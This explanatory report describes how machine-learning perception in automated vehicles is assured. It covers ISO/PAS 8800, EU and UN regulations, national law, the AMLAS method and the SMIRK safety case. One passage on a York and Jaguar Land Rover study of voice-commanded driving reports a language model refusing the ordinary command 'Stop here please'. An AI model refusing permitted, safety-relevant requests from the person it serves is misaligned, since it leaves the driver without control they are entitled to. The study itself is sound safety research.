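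The vehicle team gives safety requirements to the AI team, which refines them into requirements it can build and test against. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for the British standards body BSI, sets out the duties at this stage, using a stop-sign detector as the example. Engineers define the input space, which covers both road conditions (weather, lighting, types of road) and the form of the data (such as image size and resolution). They must trace each refined requirement to either something the vehicle team specified or a possible cause of error, and justify that the refined requirements are sufficient.

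If developers find that the network cannot meet a requirement, or meets it only in daylight, they must report this to the vehicle team, which can add a sensor or restrict where the car drives. The stage produces three documents: the definition of the input space, the AI safety requirements, and a record of known insufficiencies and the conditions in which they occur.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* shows how to derive requirements for the hands-off feature. The Qualcomm engineers start with the requirement that the car use diverse sensors to confirm that it is on a permitted road, and they derive nine requirements from it. Some come from general properties such as robustness. For example, the loss of accuracy must stay below 1% when the satellite position is off by five metres. Others come from an analysis of what could go wrong.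 One of these requires the car to alert the driver and begin to slow down within a tenth of a second if the module's confidence that the car is on a permitted road drops below 0.80.

Their reliability requirement has the same problem with units as recall. At least 99% of the module's judgements must be correct, with no more than one false judgement in ten hours. Another requirement has the module calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a judgement, the module makes at least 180,000 in ten hours, and a 1% error rate allows at least 1,800 false ones. The two limits are compatible only if the ten-hour limit applies to something rarer, such as an error that lasts long enough for the car to act on it. The engineers offer the list as a proof of concept, but a real specification would have to define the unit.

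### Architecture, data and testing

Once the requirements are set, developers choose a design and explain why the chosen type of AI can meet them. They allocate requirements to individual components and add measures against the errors that remain. Some measures are part of the architecture, such as a second detector that uses a different sensor. Others are part of development, such as a training method that makes the network less sensitive to noise. Annex G of the August 2024 draft lists many such measures, including detecting inputs unlike the training data and calibrating the network's confidence scores.

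Developers must also examine how the car's computer differs from those used in development. Engineers often compress a network to fit a car's processor, and the compressed version may make different errors. According to Hawkins, this stage produces the architecture, a description of the development process, and the trained component.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define a life cycle for each dataset, from requirements and design through collection and checking to maintenance. They must analyse how gaps in the data could cause the network to violate a safety requirement, and decide on countermeasures. Each requirement on the data must trace to a requirement on the network. For example, if the detector must find pedestrians in snow, a data requirement must specify images of pedestrians in snow. This work produces a specification of the data, the safety analyses, and evidence from every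 phase of the life cycle.

This lets an assessor audit a dataset and see, for example, whether the team considered snow and what they did about it. It does not show how many images are enough, because that depends on the error rate the network has to reach, which comes from the requirements.

Testing consists of verification, which checks the AI system against its own requirements, and validation, which checks that it fulfils the vehicle team's requirements once installed in the larger system. Developers test components separately where they can, and then test the integrated system. They derive test cases partly with methods from ISO 26262, such as testing at the limits of the permitted inputs. Every test case needs a pass/fail criterion. The outputs are a verification report, the integrated system and a validation report.

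A detector's pass criterion usually has to apply to a set of images rather than a single one, because the detector will miss some objects in any large set. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* lists statistical testing as a suitable method, with engineers measuring recall or precision and attaching a confidence interval. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section of about a page on metrics and thresholds and an informative annex on common metrics, but the project still has to set the threshold values.

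### Safety analysis, operation and the assurance argument

Safety analysis runs alongside design and testing. Engineers look for errors that could violate a requirement, trace their causes and choose measures against them. They can adapt techniques such as fault trees, which work back from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. When a test reveals an error, engineers estimate its effect on safety and then look for the root cause in the requirements, the data or the network design. If a detector misses people in wheelchairs, the cause might be a data specification that omits them. Engineers would then add a data requirement as well as a new set of images.

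Before release, the developer also has to set up processes to monitor the AI system in operation, collect data from the field, evaluate the risk and respond if it is too high. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* notes that a modified AI system needs fresh approval before it returns to service. A company that retrains its detector every month must therefore be able to renew its safety evidence just as often. ISO also provides for periodic re-evaluation of the safety case, so the developer may have to reconsider whether the system is safe when traffic changes, even if the network stays the same.

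ISO calls the safety case an assurance argument, meaning a structured argument that links a claim about safety to evidence and stated assumptions. Teams start it early and complete it as results come in from the other work. In Hawkins's example, the argument is built in parts, which use the requirements, the data, the choice of model and the test results to support the claim. A reviewer should be able to find the evidence and assumptions behind any claim in the finished argument.

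The published text has sections on types of evidence and on how to evaluate an argument, and about a page on the role of numerical targets and qualitative arguments. An annex gives an example argument, whose subject in the title changed from "an AI-based vehicle function" in the August 2024 draft to "an AI system" in the published version. The newer title fits the document's scope better, since an argument about a detector does not by itself establish that the car is safe.

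### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open

ISO/PAS 8800 gives no detailed requirements that would secure an acceptably low risk, as ISO acknowledges in the introduction. A developer can therefore follow every clause and still have to argue separately that the result is safe enough. In the introduction, ISO also leaves hazard and risk analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a specific standard such as ISO/TS 5083. The document focuses on machine learning in general, according to ISO's catalogue page, and does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, which most detectors use.

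Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into error rates or other measurable targets and assigned them to the AI component under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They argue that those standards do not provide a way to do this for Level 3 systems.

Hawkins's example supports them. Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and attributes that number to an analysis in line with ISO 26262. That standard sets no such rates for software and does not cover nominal performance.

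The Qualcomm derivation has the same gap. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* suggests a vehicle-level target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres, and allows the module one false judgement in ten hours, or 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. The module may therefore be wrong 1,000 times for each undesired event the target permits. The driver or the rest of the system must make the other 999 errors harmless, but the derivation doesn't show that they would. The engineers propose to estimate the vehicle-level risk from tests and tighten the requirements until it meets the target, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This can work if tests can measure the vehicle-level risk, but at Level 3 and above they would require impractically long distances.

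The duty to report shortfalls partly answers the criticism. The first breakdown of the requirements need not be right, because the AI team can report that a requirement cannot be met and the vehicle team can change the design. But the vehicle team then has to judge how much a recall of 96% instead of 98% adds to the risk of a crash, which requires the same missing calculation. The criticism therefore holds for Level 3 and above. It is weaker at Level 2, because a supervising driver makes it possible to test many requirements on the whole vehicle.

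### Two trials

The neural network that estimates battery charge in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* comes from a trial at RISE, a Swedish research institute. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and in extreme cases catch fire. A simple monitor without AI reads the voltage and temperature and blocks the network's output if the battery approaches a dangerous state. ISO 26262 covers the monitor and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network, a division the researchers recommend. Safety still depends on the network itself wherever the monitor can't catch its errors.

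They then tested how the network reacts to faulty sensors by forcing one bit at a time in the 64-bit sensor readings to stay at 0 or 1 throughout a discharge. Faults in the voltage readings distorted the charge estimate most and faults in the temperature readings least, even though forcing bits to 0 changed the temperature data more than the voltage or current data. The size of an input error was therefore a poor guide to its effect on the output, and engineers would have to test the network to find out which faults are dangerous.

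The trial shows how to divide an AI system between the two standards, but it is not a complete assessment. The researchers did not test the monitor, and the data covered only discharging, although overcharging happens during charging. The experiment also dealt with corrupted inputs, so it provides little evidence of how often the network is wrong when the sensors work. That harder question would arise with a camera system, to which ISO 21448 would also apply.

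The other trial concerns language models that turn a driver's spoken commands into actions. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, used an open-source system called Talk2Drive. Speech recognition software transcribes the command, a language model selects a script, and the script controls the vehicle. The researchers tested four models with 30 commands each, without driving a car.

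The fastest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action. A car at 50 km/h travels about 25 metres in that time. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, one command took 105 seconds. GPT-3.5 Turbo also refused to carry out the command "Stop here please". In another run, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane, but the speech recognition returned empty text and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a change to the left lane.

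These examples do not show how often such failures happen. The models agreed with a simple keyword rule on 57% to 70% of commands, but this does not measure their accuracy, because the rule itself wrongly responded to "Please speed up" with a lane change. Newer models have also replaced all four. The more lasting result is that a car maker that buys access to a general-purpose model cannot carry out much of the dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800, because it has little control over the model's training data or development. Feakins and colleagues also found that the standard has only a few short sections on value alignment, which ISO defines as behaviour in line with human values and the expected human intent. One suggested method, reward modelling, trains a model on human preferences, but this is expensive and usually controlled by the model's developer. The researchers had to mark several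 branches of their draft safety argument for the system as incomplete.

### Related documents and the next edition

ISO/TS 5083, published after ISO/PAS 8800, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report for all industries. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the report's general framework, including its ideas on redundancy and virtual testing, to road vehicles, but does not explicitly use its classes of AI technology. The report's successor, TS 22440, is to contain requirements as well as guidance. A project page from the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence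 — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, describes requirements for the same three uses. The comment period for a draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800 is due for revision. ISO had planned a second part in the same format, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, but in early March 2026 it received a proposal for a full international standard instead, and on 16 March it abandoned the second part. In October, it registered two parts of the new standard as projects on the same day, one on general requirements and the other, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on vocabulary and concepts. A technical report with worked examples, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, has been in preparation since June 2026. The published scopes of the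 two new parts cover dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by AI errors, but do not mention acceptance criteria or how to divide them among components.

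## What vehicle regulators require and whether they set a number

ISO leaves developers to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and so does most vehicle law. The main exception is an EU regulation with a footnote that gives a rate of deaths per hour as an example. None of the EU, the United Nations, Britain, the United States or China sets a miss rate for a perception network.

### How a voluntary standard acquires legal weight

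ISO standards, including ISO 26262, are voluntary and bind a company only if a law or contract refers to them. They still influence approval authorities and courts, and how much depends on how a country regulates vehicles.

European countries, Japan and many others use type approval. Before a model goes on sale, a government authority examines the design, often with help from a testing organisation, and issues a certificate. Many of the rules come from a 1958 UN agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. According to the European Commission (2025), this agreement allowed the EU to repeal more than 50 of its own directives and use UN regulations instead. An authority judging whether engineers worked methodically will usually expect evidence organised around the ISO standards.

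In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, without advance design approval from the federal regulator, NHTSA. NHTSA can test cars already on sale and order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety.

Product liability applies under both systems. After a crash, a court may ask whether the car was defective, and either side can cite the ISO standards as evidence of good practice. Compliance with a voluntary standard helps the manufacturer's case but does not decide it. A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. It lets a court presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

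### The EU's fatality rate

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU. It covers robotaxis, shuttles and other vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles that run on fixed routes between two hubs, and automated valet parking. An older UN regulation, No. 157, covers Level 3 motorway systems.

The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, which the Commission defines as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer must also define its own acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them, considering any available information on accidents, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art.

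In a footnote to this duty, the Commission draws on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars to suggest "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10-7 fatalities per hour" that manufacturers might use when they bring a system to market. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is one death in ten million hours. Suppose a company runs 1,500 robotaxis for 3,000 hours a year each, or about eight hours a day. At this rate, the fleet would average one death about every 2.2 years. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, the fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death, which would take nearly seven years. The manufacturer therefore cannot prove the figure by road testing before launch.

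In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress that the footnote is only an example. They allow rates per kilometre or per trip, counts of injuries or collisions, and qualitative criteria. They suggest comparing a robotaxi with a taxi and an automated shuttle with a bus. They also warn that general accident statistics do not isolate competent and careful drivers, and that drivers in fatal crashes are not typical of that group. A manufacturer could allow for this by choosing a stricter threshold.

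The guidance describes three ways to estimate the remaining risk. The manufacturer can simulate many variations of each traffic scenario and weight the results by how often the scenario occurs. It can replay recorded journeys with the current software. It can also divide the acceptance criterion into smaller criteria for separate insufficiencies and test each one on the road. This third method requires that the insufficiencies be sufficiently independent by design and dangerous only when they occur together. It could give a perception network its own target, but the guidance is voluntary and does not set a number for it. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend combining these calculations with qualitative arguments.

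The European Commission requires evidence of safety both overall and for each safety-relevant scenario. If a shuttle halved total injuries but hit cyclists at junctions more often than human drivers do, it would pass the overall test but fail the scenario test. A low overall injury rate therefore does not make up for a network that often fails to detect one kind of road user, at least if the manufacturer has defined a scenario in which the weakness appears.

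### Numbers for particular situations

The same regulation sets numerical requirements for particular traffic situations. They apply to the whole vehicle, which can meet them only if its perception works.

| Requirement | What it counts | Exposure | Who shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (example only) | Deaths | Hours of operation | The manufacturer, by a method it chooses and justifies |
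| No collision at up to 60 km/h | Collisions with a pedestrian crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h | Each encounter on urban and rural roads | The manufacturer, with checks and tests by the authority |
| Impact speed cut by at least 20 km/h | Speed lost before hitting a pedestrian or cyclist who was hidden from view | Each such encounter | As above |
| No collision if the time to collision is above 1.64 seconds | Collisions with a vehicle that cuts in while travelling 60 km/h slower | Each cut-in by a vehicle visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand | As above |

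The last row is the closest thing to a legal time limit on perception. The 1.64-second figure is based on a car that starts emergency braking within 0.1 seconds of the cut-in, brakes at up to 6 m/s², and carries only seated, belted passengers. Since the other vehicle must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the cut-in, the system has at least 0.82 seconds to detect it and start braking. A camera taking ten images a second records about eight in that time. The car could still comply if the detector missed the vehicle in several of those images, provided the tracker recognised the danger in time.

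None of the requirements for particular situations includes a permitted failure rate. The car "shall avoid" the collision, and the pedestrian requirement that Werling and colleagues criticised similarly allowed no misses. But a test with a few runs can only detect frequent failures. If a car stops for the dummy in all 20 runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about 14%, even assuming that the runs represent real traffic. Manufacturers may also depart from the listed parameters if they document their assumptions, show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk and support this with operational data.

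The approval authority spot-checks the manufacturer's analysis rather than repeating all of it, tests selected functions on a track and observes the vehicle in real traffic. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a later addendum to the guidance, describes the authority's role as judging whether the evidence is suitable, robust and broad enough, and sampling it, partly through its own tests. The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes it uses to manage safety from design to retirement. The certificate lasts at most three years. Once the authority grants approval, the law deems the remaining risk acceptable for entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety.

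Some of these duties concern perception. The European Commission defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from causes that include functional insufficiencies, such as false and missed detections. The manufacturer has to analyse situations in which the system misinterprets its surroundings, and the authority must test critical scenarios, such as one with an object that is hard to detect. The regulation mentions learning only once, where it requires a manufacturer that uses continuous learning algorithms to document how they process data. That duty does not cover the usual kind of network, which developers freeze before installation.

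### The 2026 amendment on parking

Until 2026, EU law allowed driverless vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted on 3 March, adds the technical requirements that the European Commission considered necessary before lifting this limit for automated valet parking. It does not change the footnote with the fatality rate.

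A parking system may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in its path. Tests use the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object around the parked car and along the route, such as behind a curve, on a ramp or in a parking space. The car must not set off while the object is beside it, and must stop if the object is in its path.

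This comes close to a requirement on the detector, but the manufacturer specifies the smallest object. Read literally, the definition depends on what the system can already do. If the system cannot detect a crawling child, the smallest relevant object would be larger than a crawling child. The approval authority can counter this because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios. The test shows that the car can detect an object of a given size in certain positions, but it does not measure how often the car misses an object of that size.

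### The UN regulation and the competent driver

WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, voted in June 2026 for two closely related sets of rules on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval under the 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Bennett Jones, 2026) dates this second regulation to 24 June. The regulation takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law.

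Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told member countries that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. The earliest it could come into force is therefore the end of January 2027.

UN News (2026) reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. This is a stricter benchmark than average traffic, which includes drunk and exhausted drivers, but it requires a definition of a competent driver. UN Regulation No. 157 provides one for some motorway situations using simple models, one of which assumes that the driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after perceiving a risk. Such models set a minimum standard for each situation, but no limit on how often an automated system may fall short of it.

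Manufacturers show compliance mainly through a safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring after release. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the rules rely on these more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The evidence has to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Under the March 2026 draft, authorities could demand audits, demonstrations or further tests if the evidence did not convince them, according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

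How well this works depends on the people who assess the safety case, and the guidance for them in Regulation No. 185 is uneven. In a paper for a UN meeting in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain listed inconsistencies in the regulation, including requirements with no provisions on how to assess them. Countries have set up workshops to exchange interpretations and recommend changes.

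### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a human benchmark. The government must write a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Act sets no numerical rate for either goal. A company that puts a vehicle forward for authorisation is legally responsible for how the vehicle drives, including any error by its perception network, but the Act sets no separate requirements for the network. The government sought evidence on the principles in 2025 and said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

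The United States has no federal standard for how well an automated driving system must drive. A manufacturer can sell a vehicle with such a system without prior approval if the vehicle meets the ordinary safety standards, some of which were written for vehicles with a driver, a steering wheel and pedals. In 2025 NHTSA widened access to exemptions and announced plans to rewrite standards that do not suit vehicles without manual controls. These steps concern the car's equipment more than how well it perceives the road.

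GlobalAutoRegs reports that on 31 July 2026 NHTSA invited comments on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, which may include chapters on safety management systems, safety cases and testing. The comment period runs until July 2027. The United States also told the UN forum that it would seek public comment on the draft global regulation. For now, the main federal constraint on a poor detector is the threat of a recall, which depends on NHTSA identifying a defect.

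US regulators set performance figures for automatic emergency braking. A 2024 NHTSA rule requires new cars to be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) in specified tests, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Like the EU's figures for particular situations, these apply to the car's response, not to the share of images in which the detector finds the pedestrian.

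China's mandatory national standards that took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026 cover cybersecurity, software updates and data recording for automated driving, but do not set a perception error rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN forum in January that the country's regulation on automated driving builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. Chinese rules may therefore become more specific than the UN's, but they may still not set a target for the learned component.

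### Vehicles under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes data and accuracy requirements that vehicle law lacks. Providers of high-risk AI must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. Their systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The Act does not specify an accuracy figure.

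These duties do not apply directly to AI covered by vehicle type-approval law. Instead, the Act requires the Commission to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components, including rules made under the same legal power as Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. This obligation began to apply only after the March 2026 amendment on parking, which contains no requirements on training data or network accuracy.

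In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main duties for high-risk AI, until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. A delay would make little direct difference to car makers, because those duties apply to them only through vehicle law. A later amendment to the vehicle rules could require car makers to declare a network's accuracy, but the Commission only has to take the Act's duties into account and can decide how to do so.

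### Why regulators avoid numbers for components

Regulators and industry want rules that fit different designs. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, welcomes the UN rules in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) because they do not tie companies to a single technical solution. A legal minimum for recall would depend on the system producing a list of objects, which an end-to-end driving network may not do. In October 2026, Japan said such networks are difficult to regulate because their transparency is limited and the cause of an accident is hard to find. It proposed identifying the issues before deciding whether special requirements are needed.

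A fixed test could also slow improvements, because a developer might need new approval each time it retrained a model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed an audited "AI management system" to avoid this. It would regulate the organisation's processes for data, model development, testing and changes instead of setting technical requirements. The law would then address the learned component more directly but, like ISO/PAS 8800, would let the developer set the recall threshold.

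Some officials think it is too early to regulate AI itself. In January 2026, Canada's representative urged experts not to regard regulation as mature enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*. The UN's expert group on AI now has until June 2027 to submit a formal document, according to GlobalAutoRegs' report on a later session.

Britain and its approval authority have examined whether a supplier could obtain approval for an automated driving system separately from the car. They saw advantages, such as not repeating the same assessment for every model. They also found that the requirements are hard to split, that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Approving a perception network separately would raise the same problems, because the harm from failing to detect an object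 depends on the tracker, the brakes and the speed of the car.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to the draft EU regulation because it let manufacturers define the acceptance criteria for their own vehicles. ETSC wanted authorities to set the criteria, and it asked for specific tests of whether a vehicle anticipates danger. The final regulation still lets manufacturers define the criteria. ETSC's objection concerns the whole vehicle, so a regulator could accept it in full without setting a number for the detector.

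ETSC has a strong case on the vehicle-level criterion, because a company with a commercial interest in approval should not have the main say in how much risk the public bears, even if an authority reviews its reasoning. Regulators have the stronger case for not setting one legal recall figure for all cars, since the same recall can be safe in a slow shuttle with three kinds of sensor and dangerous in a fast car with one. But a regulator could still require each manufacturer to state the error rate its design can tolerate and show how that rate follows from the vehicle's target. The EU application form already covers the vehicle's basic performance in detecting objects and the uncertainty of the test results, so an approval authority could request that calculation without a change in the law.

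## The view that safety must be argued, with test scores as one part of the evidence

Under the new UN rules, manufacturers show that an automated vehicle is safe mainly through a safety case, and no regulator sets a miss rate for its detector. Many safety engineers think this is the right approach. They hold that a test score alone cannot establish that a learned component is safe, because someone must also explain how the score relates to the car, the road and the possible harm. They want developers to present that explanation as a structured argument that others can challenge.

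This view is strongest among a research group at the University of York and the engineers who wrote ISO/PAS 8800, which requires an assurance argument. It also underlies UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. The standard requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and lists topics the case must address, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance. Developers must also define safety performance indicators, measurements used after release to detect false claims in the safety case.

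The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists safety cases alongside software testing as a verification technique. The York group instead treats testing as one source of evidence within the safety case.

### Why a score needs an argument

Suppose a detector finds 99% of the pedestrians in a test set. To conclude that a car with this detector is safe, an engineer has to assume that the test images resemble the roads where the car will drive, that the labels are correct, that the missed 1% are not mostly children, and that the rest of the car can cope with the misses. The score does not establish any of this, so anyone who relies on it is also making these assumptions, whether or not they have written them down.

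Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish claims about safety from claims about performance. A detector might read a motorway sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, so that the car brakes on the main carriageway for a sign meant for the exit. Errors of the same kind can also differ in danger, even though an accuracy figure counts them equally. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph.

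Confidence intervals cover only part of the uncertainty about whether a system is safe. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use a four-level hierarchy of uncertainty. The first two levels cover randomness in the world and the statistical uncertainty of a measurement. The third is whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth is whether anyone understands the structure that produced the data. A larger test set narrows the confidence interval but does not show that the engineers thought of every relevant kind of road. Burton and Herd consider reliable numbers impossible at the fourth level, and they conclude that a robust case for safety needs qualitative arguments as well as quantitative evidence.

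### Five principles for software safety

In 2013 Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, all at York, reduced the software safety standards of several industries to five principles. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, examine what keeps AI-based systems from reaching the integrity of conventional ones. They trace the gaps to uncertainty in the assurance argument and propose extensions to conventional methods, which they expect to narrow the gaps rather than close them. Each principle is harder to satisfy when the software is learned:

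1. Developers define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards. With a learned component, they have to translate the hazard into something they can measure. Hawkins and colleagues note that a model generally offers no direct measure of risk, so developers must use substitutes such as the number of correct detections.
2. Developers preserve the intent of those requirements as they work out the details. With a network, the details are in the training data, and nobody can tell from a million images exactly what the network will learn.
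3. Developers show that the software satisfies its requirements. Tests cover only a sample of situations, and mathematical proofs about networks tend to cover narrow properties. A proof that the output for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06 reveals little about how the network copes with rain, as Hawkins and colleagues observe.
4. Developers find and control dangerous behaviour that the software itself introduces. Programmers know many common coding mistakes and can look for them. A network's dangerous habits arise in training, and developers may discover them only when a test happens to expose them.
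5. Developers establish more confidence where the software contributes more to risk. ISO 26262 does this through ASILs. In 2023 Burton and Herd saw no consensus in industry on which methods were sufficient for a safety-critical learned function, and ISO/PAS 8800 left that question open.

### The semantic gap

The second principle is hard to satisfy because people's intentions for a system are richer and vaguer than anything they write in its specification. Safety engineers call this the semantic gap. Burton and Herd give three causes: the environment is complex and unpredictable, the system and its interactions with people are too, and the system takes over decisions from a human without the human's understanding of them.

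A driver told to "brake for pedestrians" knows that this includes a child on a scooter and a man who has fallen over in the road, but not a life-size photograph of a person on the back of a bus. Developers of a detector have to write a more exact requirement. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the requirement becomes a rule that no box the detector draws around a pedestrian in an image may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

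A detector could satisfy that rule for every pedestrian in the test set and still miss a person lying in the road, if the set contains nobody lying down. A higher recall would not reveal the problem, because recall is the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector finds, and none of those are lying down. More varied data would help, but someone still has to think of the missing cases and decide, for example, whether a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian.

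### AMLAS, from requirement to deployment

AMLAS is the York group's method for building a safety case for a learned component. Developers work through six stages and return to an earlier one when a later one exposes a problem. At the end of each stage, they fill in a template that forms one part of the safety case. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which engineers divide a claim into smaller claims until evidence directly supports each one, and record their assumptions and justifications.

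In the first stage, the vehicle team gives the component a safety requirement. In the guidance's example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, and locate them correctly, when the car is 50 metres away from it. The requirement does not yet mention machine learning. It can be less demanding if another sensor or a human provides a backup. The vehicle team also supplies the acceptable level of risk, and AMLAS includes an explicit assumption that the team has identified the right requirements.

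The second stage turns this into requirements for the model's performance and robustness. For example, the model must identify any person in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose. Developers then check whether a model that met these requirements would make the car safe. They can ask experts to review the requirements, or simulate a car whose detector performs exactly as specified.

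The third stage deals with data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Recognising 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction involves 16,856 combinations. Few projects can collect images of them all, so developers have to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable. The stage also requires three separate datasets, for developing the model, testing it internally and verifying it. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and the developers never see this data.

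In the fourth stage, developers train the model and log their decisions. If five candidate models all reach the minimum accuracy for every class of object, but each is best at a different class, choosing among them is a safety decision, and the developers have to justify it in the log. In the fifth stage, people sufficiently independent of the developers verify the model against each requirement.

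In the last stage, engineers install the model in the vehicle and test the whole system in realistic scenarios. They list the errors they expect and show that the vehicle tolerates them. They also monitor the assumptions behind the safety case. For instance, if a detector is only meant for daylight, the car needs to measure the light and hand over control when it gets too dark. In one example from the guidance, a model has 80% accuracy per image, and the system corrects its errors by taking the majority result from several consecutive images. That works only if the errors are scattered, so the safety case would need evidence that they are.

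### The safety case for SMIRK

Company safety cases are rarely public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Researchers at the Swedish institute RISE and several engineering companies built the safety case using AMLAS and the ISO 21448 process, and released the code, data and all 34 documents that AMLAS calls for.

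When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly filter, compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects anything too unfamiliar. The filter is meant to prevent false braking for objects such as traffic cones, because the driver would have no chance to counteract it. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses.

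The team chose almost ideal conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Engineers who had not developed the model then tested it on about 209,000 images. Nearly all came from sequences showing one of three simulated people who did not appear in the training data: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

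| Requirement | Limit used in the test | Detector alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The engineers concluded that the system with the filter met every requirement. In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity each time, and it never braked for a simple shape such as a cone. The car still hit the pedestrian in two encounters. In one, the pedestrian was running towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. Borg and colleagues do not explain why emergency braking had so little effect over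 that distance. Both runs counted as passes because the requirement was to start braking, not to avoid the collision.

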